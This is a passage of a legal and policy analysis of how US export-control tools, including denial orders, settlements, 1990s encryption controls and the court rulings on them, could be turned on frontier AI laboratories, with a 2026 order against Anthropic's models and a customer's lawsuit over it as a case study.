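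A denial order poses a small risk to a laboratory's chip purchases inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in its *Export administration regulations* that denial orders also prohibit some domestic transfers. The standard order forbids anyone to help a denied company acquire an item that "has been or will be exported from the United States". If a factory in Arizona makes a chip and sends it to Taiwan for packaging, the chip has arguably been exported, even though it comes back before the laboratory buys it. The laboratory could argue that the finished chip is a different item, but a supplier with many other customers might decline the sale rather than risk a violation.

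A laboratory that designs its own chips has a more serious problem, because neither it nor a partner acting on its behalf could send a design to a factory in Taiwan. The laboratory would have to buy other companies' chips, which could delay its next data center by a year or more but would not affect the chips it already had.

BIS can also limit an order to certain items, destinations or customers. If an order covered only items on the Commerce Control List, the laboratory's foreign engineers could mostly keep working, because most of what they work with is not on that list.

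### Three small manufacturers and ZTE

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used a temporary denial order against American companies. On June 7, 2022, it denied the export privileges of Quicksilver Manufacturing, Rapid Cut and US Prototype, which shared a rental mailbox in North Carolina. According to the bureau's *Temporary Denial Order Issued for Illegal Export* (2022), American customers sent these companies drawings of satellite, rocket and defense prototypes for 3-D printing. The companies sent the drawings to manufacturers in China without a license or the customers' consent, then imported the finished parts.

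According to Asian Legal Business, an American aerospace company reported an unauthorized export in February 2020. BIS issued the denial order more than two years after that first warning, so it appears to interpret an "imminent" violation broadly. It renewed the order in December 2022, partly because someone in China had told Rapid Cut's customers to cancel their purchases and buy from a Chinese company instead.

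At the next renewal, in June 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited the order to items on the Commerce Control List. The *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges* notes that EAR99 items generally need no license for China and had not caused the violations. BIS also gave the companies credit for trying to document what they had done. A laboratory could ask for the same treatment, but the argument would be harder to make if a letter had imposed a license requirement on its EAR99 code.

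The order left these companies free to make parts in North Carolina for American customers, but it hurt them because their business depended on sending drawings to China. Training a model does not depend on exports in this way.

ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, is the best-known example of a company that a denial order nearly destroyed. It had conspired for years to supply American equipment to Iran. In March 2017 it admitted 380 violations, including hundreds for shipments to North Korea and 96 for obstructing the investigation, and agreed to pay civil and criminal penalties of up to $1.19 billion. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order but suspended it on condition that ZTE commit no further violations.

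ZTE falsely told the government that it was disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. It had not sent the letters of reprimand it described, and it paid full bonuses to nearly all the employees concerned. After ZTE admitted this, BIS activated the denial order on April 15, 2018. In the Federal Register's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018), BIS reasoned that paying $892 million had not made ZTE truthful, so paying another $300 million was unlikely to do so.

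Within weeks, ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. BNN Bloomberg reported in *China's ZTE Ceases Major Operations After U.S. Trade Ban* that the company relied on American parts, including chips from Qualcomm and optical components from Lumentum. The law firm Wiley noted in *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018) that the order stopped American suppliers from selling ZTE even off-the-shelf components and software.

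In June ZTE agreed to a new settlement that raised the total civil penalty to $1.761 billion. This consisted of $361 million it had already paid, another $1 billion in cash, and $400 million in an escrow account that BIS could claim if ZTE broke the terms. Once ZTE had paid, BIS lifted the order on July 13, 89 days after activating it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018). BIS kept a new ten-year denial order in reserve.

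ZTE collapsed because it was a foreign company that needed American parts. Every part Qualcomm shipped to it was an export, so the denial order immediately cut off its supply. An American laboratory gets most of what it needs without exports. The same order would take away its foreign revenue, its foreign data centers and much of the work of its foreign staff, but the laboratory would keep its domestic chips, American engineers and American customers.

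That could still stop a small laboratory, or one that borrows heavily in the expectation that its foreign sales will grow. A large laboratory would suffer a severe loss but could still train models. If the order lasted for years, as it has for Mahan Airways, the laboratory's rivals could use their foreign revenue to outspend it, and it might fall behind the frontier even though no one had prohibited it from training.

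### Pausing training to settle a case

A company may agree to stop training because that costs less than fighting. Suppose a laboratory earns $20 billion a year, 40 percent of it abroad. A denial order that halted its foreign business for 180 days would cost it about $4 billion in revenue. If officials offered to drop the matter in return for a three-month pause in training that would cost $1 billion, the laboratory would have a strong reason to accept, even if its lawyers expected to win eventually.

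The pressure could be much greater on a laboratory that belongs to a larger company. BIS can extend a denial order to companies related to the denied one by ownership or control. Google trains frontier models and also sells phones, advertising and cloud services worldwide. If BIS threatened to extend an order to the whole group, pausing a training run would look like a small loss by comparison. The threat would also be less credible, because carrying it out would disrupt a large part of the world's internet services and, presumably, the stock market.

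BIS could obtain a pause in training through a settlement. It would send the laboratory draft charges listing unlicensed releases to foreign engineers. The laboratory would agree to a fine and a ten-year denial order, which BIS would suspend as long as the laboratory kept certain promises. One promise would be not to continue training the model in question until an outside auditor confirmed that foreign staff couldn't reach the weights. BIS would not need to prove that training is an export, because the laboratory would have agreed to the pause.

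Section 4819 expressly preserves BIS's authority to settle cases. The agency's guidelines mention suspended denial orders, employee training, audits and "other compliance measures" as possible settlement terms. Cadence, for example, had to accept two outside audits covering the period to 2028, and could lose its export privileges if it did not complete them.

ZTE's settlement imposed much more control over how the company was run. ZTE had to replace its entire board and senior leadership and pay for a compliance coordinator whose team answered to BIS, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018). It also had to submit nine audit reports and keep its export records where American officials could access them, according to JD Supra. Commerce called these terms the most severe penalty BIS had ever imposed on a company, as quoted in Benton Institute's *Commerce Sec Ross Announces $1.4 Billion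 ZTE Settlement*.

So BIS has already used a settlement to obtain something it could not simply have ordered. But all of ZTE's settlement terms were meant to make it obey export law, after its managers had lied to the government about its compliance. None of the terms stopped ZTE from developing a product. The undertakings that ended the June 2026 order against Anthropic did not limit training either.

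Critics would call a forced pause punishment without a rule, and they would have a good case. The civil penalties Congress listed are fines, the loss of licenses and a ban on exporting. Even if BIS won on every charge at a hearing, it could not order the laboratory to stop training. A settlement that required a pause would therefore give BIS more than it could win at a hearing. It would also leave doubtful legal theories untested, such as the claim that every foreign API call is an export, and other laboratories would not know whether they were expected to pause too.

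Officials would answer that every settlement includes concessions the other side didn't have to make. A company that thinks the charges are weak can refuse and ask for a hearing. That answer is less convincing when a temporary denial order is already in force, because the company loses money every day it waits. How fair the bargain is depends mostly on the violation. Pausing training until the laboratory fixes its security is a sensible remedy if foreign engineers copied restricted weights, and the rule against using an item after a violation gives it some legal basis. The same pause would be unrelated to a violation such as a late report about a shipment of chips to Norway.

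A pause obtained this way would also be hard to enforce for long. If the laboratory resumed training early, BIS could activate the suspended denial order, but the order would not stop it from training models in Texas with American staff. A laboratory that had used the pause to prepare replacements for its foreign engineers and find more US customers might decide to resume training and accept the denial order.

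## Encryption export controls in the 1990s

A company may weaken what it sells at home to protect its sales abroad, even if no order or settlement requires it. In the 1990s, American software companies could freely make and sell encryption (software that scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it) inside the United States, but they needed a license to export a strong version. Many of them sold everyone the weak version rather than maintain two products. This episode is the closest there has been to a test of whether an export rule can restrict software that Americans make and use at home.

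### Encryption as a weapon

Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled encryption exports under the same law as weapons exports. Its Munitions List included software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information" (quoted in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, D.D.C. 1996). A company that wanted to sell an encrypted email program in Germany therefore went through the same licensing system as a company selling military radar. The government restricted these exports because the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, and good encryption makes them unreadable.

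In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed on quick export approval for mass-market programs with weak encryption, meaning keys of up to 40 bits. The State Department generally moved these programs to the Commerce Department's more lenient list, as the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tests a million keys a second would try them all in about 13 days, and a hundred such computers would need three hours. Each extra bit doubles the work, so one such computer would need about 2,300 years for a 56-bit key. Forty-bit keys could keep out a casual snoop, but they were intentionally weak enough for an intelligence agency to break. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's web browser in eight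 days, mostly with ordinary office workstations.

### The move to Commerce in November 1996

President Clinton transferred export controls on nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department on November 15, 1996. The White House (1996) explained that people increasingly used encryption for legitimate privacy reasons and that the encryption market mattered to the American economy. Commerce took over the controls on December 30 through an interim rule (Federal Register, 1996).

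The transfer did not make encryption an ordinary commercial product. In Executive Order 13026, Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, attached several special conditions:

- Exporters could not get the controls lifted by showing that foreign companies sold something comparable. Commerce could consider this, but didn't have to.
- The Justice Department got a vote on the committees that reviewed disputed licenses.
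- Commerce had to control help and training for foreign persons as strictly as the State Department had.
- Officials had to treat encryption software as a product with a function, and not as "technology", whatever information it contained.

The last condition prepared the government for a free speech challenge by letting it argue that it was controlling a tool and not an idea. BIS made the opposite choice in 2025 when it classified model weights as technology, which made it harder to argue that controlling weights has nothing to do with information.

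Clinton also wanted the controls to encourage "key recovery", a system in which a third party keeps a copy of each key and can give it to officials. Under a plan the administration had announced in October 1996, companies could export 56-bit products for up to two years if they committed to building key recovery into later ones.

### Weaker products at home

The administration said publicly that it was not seeking legislation to "in any way restrict the domestic use of cryptography", according to *Basic Principles of Current National Cryptography Policy*. But the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes how the administration used export controls to try to influence which products Americans could buy, because most companies did not want to pay for separate domestic and export versions. Giving the Justice Department a vote fits this account, since the department's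 main interest was in reading the messages of criminals in the United States.

Netscape made two versions of its browser, an American one with 128-bit keys and an export one with 40-bit keys. Anyone could download the export version, but Americans who wanted the stronger one had to buy a copy or, later, pass an eligibility check before downloading it. By most accounts, the majority of American users didn't bother to get it. Netscape had no easy way to tell Americans from foreigners over the internet, an obstacle much like the one that led Anthropic to shut down its models for all users in June 2026.

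Lotus Notes, a program for email and shared documents, used 64-bit keys in the United States but at first only 40-bit keys abroad. For its 1996 release, Lotus reached a compromise with the NSA. Foreign customers also got 64-bit keys, but the software attached 24 of those bits to each message in a form that only the NSA could read. The NSA then had to guess only the other 40 bits, while anyone else had to guess all 64, which took about 17 million times as much work. Lotus kept its foreign customers, but it had to build a weakness into the product and keep supporting a separate American edition.

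The National Research Council concluded that many vendors, because they needed to sell internationally, had weakened both the products they exported and those they sold to Americans. Americans so had fewer strong products to choose from, although no law restricted what they could buy. The council's evidence came largely from the industry, which had an interest in blaming the controls. But vendors also told the council that they were at the mercy of the export regulators, which gave them a considerable incentive not to complain in public.

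Some of the damage lasted long after the controls. Web servers and browsers had to support "export-grade" encryption to communicate with foreign users, and many programmers never removed it. In March 2015, researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, which let an attacker who could intercept a connection make some modern browsers accept a 512-bit RSA key. This is a different kind of key from the ones above, and much weaker than its length suggests. Attackers could break one within hours using about $100 of rented computing power. The researchers' scans found that 36.7 percent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted these keys, including the server for the NSA's public website.

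Two months later another team announced Logjam, a similar flaw in a different method of agreeing on keys. It affected 8.4 percent of the million most popular websites. After a week of preparation, the team could break a connection in about a minute. The same preparation worked for 82 percent of the vulnerable servers because they used the same underlying number.

These figures count exposed servers and don't measure how many people were attacked. A FREAK attack also required a bug in the user's browser. Still, the export rule seems to have had an unintended effect, because it was making American websites less secure in 2015, fifteen years after the government had relaxed it.

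### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

Encryption was also much easier to write and spread than the Munitions List was designed to handle. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") in June 1991. It let ordinary people encrypt email with keys far longer than 40 bits. Someone put it on the internet, and people abroad were soon using it.

Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a license. He could have gone to prison for giving away software that any American could legally use. In January 1996 the government dropped the case without charging him or explaining why, so it never had to prove in court that posting a program on an American computer was an export.

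Zimmermann's supporters got around the rule by printing PGP's source code, because the government did not control the export of printed pages. The MIT Press published the code as a book in 1995, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed copies of a later version and turned them back into working software.

The investigation did not stop Zimmermann from developing PGP, but it frightened other people. In the lawsuit described below, Daniel Bernstein submitted statements from several people who had run into trouble with the State Department. One of them, the law professor Peter Junger, said he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the rules.

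### Three lawsuits over source code

Phil Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm, tested whether export controls treated code on paper and code on disk differently. In 1994 he asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with many pages of source code. The department decided that the book was free to export, but later decided that a floppy disk with the same code was a munition.

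Karn sued, and lost in March 1996. Judge Charles Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the Munitions List. He assumed that the First Amendment covered the code, but found that the government was restricting the disk because of what it could do, not because of the ideas in it. Karn objected that the code was already available abroad, but the judge declined to question the President's judgment on that point. He added that without the control, foreign intelligence services would have more encryption products to choose from.

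Karn's appeal never produced a ruling on these points. According to his history of the dispute, *The Applied Cryptography Case* (Karn 2000), the appeals court sent the case back in January 1997 because control of encryption exports had just moved to Commerce. Commerce also refused to exempt the disk from export controls, so he sued again. He let the court dismiss the case as moot after the rules changed in 2000, and wrote that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

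Bernstein had a stronger free speech case because he wanted to share research. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written a short encryption program called Snuffle, partly to make fun of the rules. The government controlled encryption but not hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly. Snuffle showed how to turn any good hash function into an encryption program. The State Department told him he needed a license to publish the code, the instructions and the academic paper, though it later said the paper was exempt.

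Trial judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein three times, first holding that source code was speech, then striking down the State Department's rules, and finally striking down the Commerce Department's. On May 6, 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, holding that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning a rule that makes people get official permission before they publish. Officials could refuse a license for any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The 90-day limit for deciding applications did not bind the President, and no court could review the decision.

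That victory lasted less than five months. The government asked for a larger group of judges to rehear the case, and on September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). Commerce then loosened the rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without rehearing it.

Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict. At a hearing in October 2002, the government's lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of them, saying, for example, that officials did not want researchers at conferences to send an email every time they changed an algorithm. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) reports that Judge Patel relied on these promises and dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v.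 U.S. Department of Justice* reports that she found he lacked standing, while Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, reports that she found the case unripe. On either ground, the threat he faced was no longer definite enough for the court to rule.

Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that four of his five programs needed a license. It let him export a printed chapter containing such code, but not an electronic copy. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that he might not be able to accept foreign students in his class, which shows that the controls could affect teaching inside the United States.

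The plaintiff in *Junger v. Daley* lost in the trial court, which considered source code too functional to count as speech. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision on April 4, 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges also said that national security could outweigh that protection if the government showed that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. They sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new regulations.

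### Source code and model weights

*Junger* is the only appeals court opinion in these three cases that still stands as a ruling on source code. It binds federal courts in four states, not including California. The Ninth Circuit had already withdrawn its opinion by June 2000, when Karn wrote that two appeals courts had held source code to be protected. Hoefer suggests that the policy debates after these suits settled that the government can control intangible code. That is true of the regulations, which still cover some encryption software, but the courts never decided how far such controls can go.

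The cases have little bearing on model weights. The Ninth Circuit panel protected source code because people write it for other people to read, and it expressly gave no opinion on object code. Weights are even harder for people to read than object code. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought that encryption code was mainly a tool for building a machine. His view was debatable when applied to a four-page program that lacked the part it needed to work, but it fits a finished AI model much better.

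A company defending open weights could still argue that publishing them is part of a scientific exchange, because other researchers test the model and study how it works. The Sixth Circuit's comparison of source code to a musical score, which most people also can't read, supports this argument somewhat. But musicians do read scores, and nobody reads weights in that way. The argument is weaker still for a laboratory that keeps its weights secret, because it isn't using them to communicate with the public.

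Private training code is closer to what these courts protected. If BIS required a license before an American engineer could show code to a foreign colleague, it would be restricting how two people discuss technical ideas. The Ninth Circuit panel said the encryption rules threatened speech that included domestic conversations with foreign nationals. It also criticized the government for "intentionally retarding the progress of the flourishing science of cryptography", and an official trying to slow AI research would probably face the same criticism. That passage carries little legal weight, however, because it comes from the withdrawn opinion.

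None of the three men claimed a right to run a program, because the controls never stopped Americans from running one. Their cases therefore do little to help a laboratory argue that the Constitution protects a training run itself.

### Why the government relaxed the controls

The government relaxed the controls in stages. In 1998 it stopped requiring companies to promise key recovery in order to export 56-bit products. This helped exporters less than it appeared to, because that summer the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. Rules that took effect on January 14, 2000 let companies export most retail encryption products of any strength after a single technical review, and let people post publicly available source code if they notified the government. Controls remained on exports to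 countries such as Iran and on some sales to foreign governments.

Foreign supply probably did the most to undermine the controls. The code in Karn's case had been on foreign websites for years, and foreign companies sold encryption products that Americans were not allowed to export. Each year, the controls did less to keep encryption from foreigners and cost American companies more.

Online shoppers needed encryption to send their card numbers safely, and American companies wanted to sell the software that provided it. In a two-year study requested by Congress, the National Research Council found that the export controls were damaging the industry and recommended relaxing them quickly, as Tech Monitor reported. In the study's chapter on policy options, the Council cautioned that ending the controls would not by itself guarantee American companies a foreign market.

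The industry also had allies in Congress, which could change the policy if the White House did not. More than half the members of the House cosponsored a bill to relax export controls on encryption. At a Senate hearing, supporters of the PROTECT bill said it would ban domestic controls and allow exports of strong products as soon as foreign products of the same strength were generally available, according to the hearing transcript.

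The lawsuits also pushed the government to loosen its controls, though it is hard to say how much. The government announced its new policy in September 1999, after it lost in *Bernstein* but before the planned rehearing, and the final rule resolved most of the plaintiffs' complaints before the judges could act. Twice in these cases, a rule change allowed the government to avoid an appeals court ruling. These changes helped the plaintiffs but left later companies without a clear precedent.

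### How frontier training compares

Frontier AI training would be much easier to control than encryption was, if the law covered it.

| | Strong encryption in the 1990s | Frontier training in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing. Snuffle's code filled less than four printed pages. | Low for finished weights, but a copy is not a training run |
| Number of developers | Anyone with the right mathematics, including a single student | A handful of American companies and a few foreign ones |
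| Need for data centers | None. PGP ran on a home computer. | Thousands of advanced chips for weeks or months |
| Foreign alternatives | Products of equal strength in many countries | Strong Chinese models, but far less computing power outside the United States |
| Nationality of staff | One American could write a strong program alone | Large teams with many foreign engineers |

AI models most resemble encryption software in how easily they can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes if each parameter uses two bytes, and a connection of ten gigabits per second could transfer it in less than half an hour. Export controls could no more contain a leaked model than they could contain PGP. But anyone who obtained the model would still need a large data center to train the next one.

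Those data centers are concentrated in the United States, which has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, compared with about 15 percent for China, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). (GPUs are the chips used for most AI training.) Encryption had no comparable bottleneck. But the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025 despite the chip controls, and Gomes counts more than two million public models on a single website by that year. A foreign customer who can't buy access to an American model may therefore have a good substitute, though not the best model available, as foreign buyers of encryption did.

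Restricting foreign employees' access to code gives officials more leverage over frontier AI laboratories than it did over encryption companies. Junger's fear about his foreign students was real, but encryption companies could manage with small American teams. A frontier laboratory would lose far more if its foreign engineers couldn't see the code.

Export controls could weaken domestic products less for AI than they did for encryption. Shortening an encryption key took almost no effort, but for many companies making a second version cost more than it was worth. An AI laboratory can offer foreigners an older model, or one with stricter safeguards, without training anything new. It also runs its models on its own servers, so it doesn't have to sell two boxed versions in shops. If it can check its customers' nationality, it has less reason than Netscape had to give Americans the weaker product.

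Training a frontier model costs so much that it can be unprofitable without foreign sales. Suppose a laboratory can train a new model for $4 billion and expects it to earn $5 billion after running costs, with 40 percent coming from abroad. If BIS barred all foreign sales, the model would earn only $3 billion, and the laboratory would lose $1 billion. It might then train a smaller model that it could sell everywhere, in which case the export rule would have changed what it trained in the United States without regulating training. The laboratory might instead accept the loss because it fears falling behind its rivals or because its investors are patient, so the rule's effect depends heavily on the laboratory's finances.

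### Did the controls work?

Critics have a good case that the encryption controls failed. PGP was abroad almost from the start, Schneier's book could be exported legally, and the government ended up allowing nearly everything it had restricted. American companies lost sales, and the controls were still making American websites less secure in 2015. These critics expect similar results from AI controls, with foreign developers filling the gap and the law mostly burdening companies that obey it.

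Defenders of the controls can reply that the government never needed to keep strong encryption from every foreigner. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so weak defaults in popular products kept many messages readable, even while experts used PGP. On this view, the controls gave intelligence agencies several useful years. They also shaped what ordinary Americans used, although no law restricted domestic encryption. The value of those years is hard to judge because the NSA does not publish what it learned during them.

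The second reading describes the domestic effects better. For most of a decade, export controls changed which products American companies made for American customers. But the controls affected the strength of mass-market products, which companies could adjust cheaply, and never stopped Americans from developing strong encryption. Zimmermann kept working on PGP during a criminal investigation, and Netscape sold 128-bit encryption at home throughout. An official who hoped to repeat this with AI could reasonably expect some laboratories to train smaller models or delay large ones to protect foreign sales. But a laboratory with enough American customers could do what Netscape did and keep building large models.

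## How an export control order can be challenged

Companies usually challenge federal orders under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the law on how agencies make decisions. Under the APA, a judge can cancel an order that is arbitrary, for instance because the agency ignored the evidence. Congress has ruled out this argument for most export controls, though a laboratory that received an is-informed letter would probably want to make it.

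### The exemption from ordinary review

Section 4821 of ECRA (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024) exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from the APA's main rules on comments, hearings and judicial review. So in June 2026, Anthropic could not have brought an ordinary APA claim that the evidence against Fable 5 was too weak to justify an order. Cloud companies likewise can't use the APA to challenge BIS for abandoning its advisory opinions on remote access without a good explanation.

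Congress kept formal hearings for civil penalties, so a laboratory could ignore a letter, wait for BIS to charge it, and contest the charges at a hearing. Few would try this, because willful disobedience carries criminal penalties.

Before ECRA, Congress included a very similar exemption in the Export Administration Act of 1979 (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, 2002). The National Academies noted that no other major export control statute had one. Congress made no distinction between an order about a shipment of chips to Shanghai and one about a company's own engineers in California, but the exemption is easier to defend for the shipment, because a judge may know little about the buyer's ties to the Chinese army.

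### Arguing that Commerce exceeded the statute

A company can still argue that Commerce did something ECRA does not allow, which lawyers call an *ultra vires* claim. *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), Judge Katsas's opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), explains why such claims rarely succeed.

Changji runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang. In July 2020 Commerce accused it of using forced labor and put it on the Entity List, which generally stops foreign companies from receiving American exports. Changji denied the accusation. It also argued that the list was only for threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, because Congress mentioned human rights in a different paragraph of the statute.

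The court used a test that the D.C. Circuit (2022) had applied eleven days earlier in a case brought by the delivery company FedEx. To win, a company has to show three things:

1. Congress ruled out review only by implication, not in express words.
2. The company has no other procedure for getting its claim reviewed.
3. The agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated "a specific prohibition in the statute that is clear and mandatory".

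Changji failed on the third point. ECRA lets Commerce take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the statute, unless the law prohibits it. One of the statute's purposes is to support US foreign policy, including on human rights, and nothing in the statute clearly forbade Commerce from listing a company for human rights abuses. Katsas repeated an earlier description of *ultra vires* claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass" and added that judges owe the executive branch extra deference on foreign policy and national security.

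The Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in ordinary cases. That may help companies a little, but the test in *Changji* is strict mainly because Congress withdrew APA review and has not restored it.

The table applies the test to the arguments a laboratory is most likely to make.

| The laboratory's argument | Prospects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
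| The model is not as dangerous as officials think | Very poor | The court will not review the agency's findings of fact |
| BIS showed no real link to military intelligence, as section 744.22(b) requires | Poor | The court doubted that breaking a regulation, as opposed to a statute, can support this kind of claim |
| Foreign engineers should be allowed to see the training code | Poor | Congress expressly covered technology transfers to foreign persons inside the United States |
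| Use of a model over the internet is not an export | Doubtful | The statute is unclear enough for the government to defend its reading |
| Commerce skipped the process that section 4817 requires for emerging technologies | Fair | The process is in the statute, but Commerce can fall back on section 744.22(b) |
| Training by Americans in Texas needs no license | Good | Congress limited in-country transfers to foreign countries |

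If BIS openly required a license for domestic training, the government would probably rely on its power to take "any other action". But Changji's case was about exports to a foreign company, which ECRA plainly covers, and the parties disputed only the reasons for stopping them. Requiring Americans to get a license to train a model at home would extend the statute to conduct it doesn't cover. An order that keeps foreign engineers from the code is legally much safer for the government and could also disrupt a training run.

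The House vote for the Remote Access Security Act may look more useful to companies in court than it is. Changji made a similar argument based on a pending bill that would have added human rights abuses to the threats Congress had listed. The court replied that a bill Congress has not enacted cannot create a clear legal command.

A company has a stronger case when Congress has specifically forbidden what the agency did. In August 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could have licenses to sell its H20 chip to China if it paid the government 15 percent of the revenue. Lawfare argues that this is illegal because ECRA expressly prohibits it, and that companies and states can sue over it.

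*Changji* binds only the federal courts in Washington. A laboratory based in San Francisco could probably sue in California, where judges might be more receptive, but section 4821 would still apply.

### Constitutional claims and appeals to Commerce

Although Congress exempted export controls from the APA, a company can still claim that an order violates the Constitution. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), FedEx argued before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the EAR denied it due process by imposing obligations so heavy that it had to stop serving some foreign customers or risk penalties. The court dismissed the suit. A laboratory could also bring a free speech claim based on the 1990s rulings about encryption code, or argue under the nondelegation doctrine that Congress gave Commerce too much power.

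An appeal inside the Commerce Department may be cheaper than a lawsuit, and the company can use it to dispute the facts. BIS's rules allow appeals of license denials and temporary denial orders. But when the Secretary has signed the order himself, as Lutnick did in June, anyone in the department who hears the appeal works for him. Even the administrative law judges may be his appointees. Changji also petitioned Commerce for relief, but it was still on the Entity List two years after Commerce added it.

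### Legion's lawsuit

The customer that sued over the June order was Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion's developers included Canadians working from Canada. Legion used Fable 5 to build and run its product, and said that losing the model had caused it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. It argued that AI advances too quickly for a company to catch up after a suspension.

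Legion filed its complaint in federal court in Washington on June 23, eleven days after the order. It asked the judge to cancel the order and to block it during the case with a preliminary injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the APA.

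The APA claim had to overcome section 4821. Legion's claim under the emergency powers statute is harder to understand, because Lutnick's letter didn't cite that statute. Legion may have been relying on the statute's protection for informational materials, which section 4817 incorporates. The ECRA claim was probably the strongest, since Legion could argue both that remote use is not an export and that Commerce had skipped the section 4817 process.

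Legion had another difficulty. Lutnick had sent the letter to Anthropic and had not told it to cut off Americans, so the government could have argued that Legion's American staff lost Fable 5 through Anthropic's own decision. Legion's answer, according to *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026), was that Anthropic had acted under threat. The criminal penalties in the letter and the 90-minute demand that came before it make that a good answer. Legion had a more direct complaint where its Canadian developers were concerned, because the order expressly covered them.

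Legion's co-founder and chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, thought the order set a dangerous precedent. He wondered what would stop the government from treating OpenAI or another developer the same way, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

The court never decided Legion's claims. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, a week after Legion filed, and Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026). Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (Spencer Fane, 2026).

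An order on a model still in training would probably produce fewer lawsuits of this kind, because customers can't easily claim to have lost a product that doesn't exist yet. The laboratory and the foreign engineers it had to take off the project would have the best claims, but an engineer on a work visa has obvious reasons not to sue the government.

### When the government withdraws an order first

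Federal courts decide only live disputes. If the government withdraws an order, a request to block it usually becomes moot, because there is nothing left to block.

Defense Distributed, an American group, posted files in 2012 that let people make plastic guns on 3-D printers. In 2013 the State Department warned the group that it might have exported controlled technical data without permission. A first lawsuit ended in a settlement in 2018. In November 2020 the group added the State Department to a second lawsuit, asking the court to stop the department from regulating the files.

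By then, the government had already published rules moving most of these files to the Commerce Department, but another court was blocking the change. It took effect in 2021, while Judge Pitman was considering a preliminary injunction. The government argued that the case was moot. Pitman (2023) agreed in March 2023, in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, because the files were now on Commerce's control list and Commerce was not a defendant. The group had pursued its claims against the State Department for more than two years without getting a ruling on whether the old rules had been lawful.

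A case doesn't always become moot when a defendant stops the challenged conduct after being sued, because the defendant might start again. Courts call this exception to mootness voluntary cessation. Pitman declined to apply the exception because the State Department had begun work on its rule in 2015 and published it ten months before becoming a defendant, so the rule was not a response to the lawsuit. He also presumed that the government was acting in good faith.

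Legion would have had a better argument for this exception if it had continued its lawsuit. Commerce lifted the order only a week after the complaint and could have reimposed it with another letter. In July the head of BIS threatened other developers with similar controls. The government could have answered that it lifted the order for reasons unrelated to Legion, because Anthropic had fixed the safeguard and accepted new commitments. The judge might also have applied a separate exception for orders that end before a court can review them and are likely to be repeated, since the June order lasted 18 days.

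Pitman refused to rule on some other gun files because he considered the dispute premature: the group had never asked the State Department whether it still controlled them. A laboratory that sues before asking BIS how it classifies a model might also be told that its suit is premature, and lose more time.

Courts can take much longer to rule on these orders than BIS takes to withdraw them. The D.C. Circuit ruled on Changji's request for a preliminary injunction nearly two years after Commerce listed the company, while BIS withdrew its 2025 letter to Cadence after forty days. Judges can rule much faster in an emergency, but they may deny the request. Judge Pitman denied Defense Distributed a temporary restraining order on the day it asked for one.

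### Why the laboratory may prefer to negotiate

Anthropic didn't join Legion's suit. When reporters asked about the suit, the company said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly. Its models were back online within three weeks of the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the arrangement a "fragile truce".

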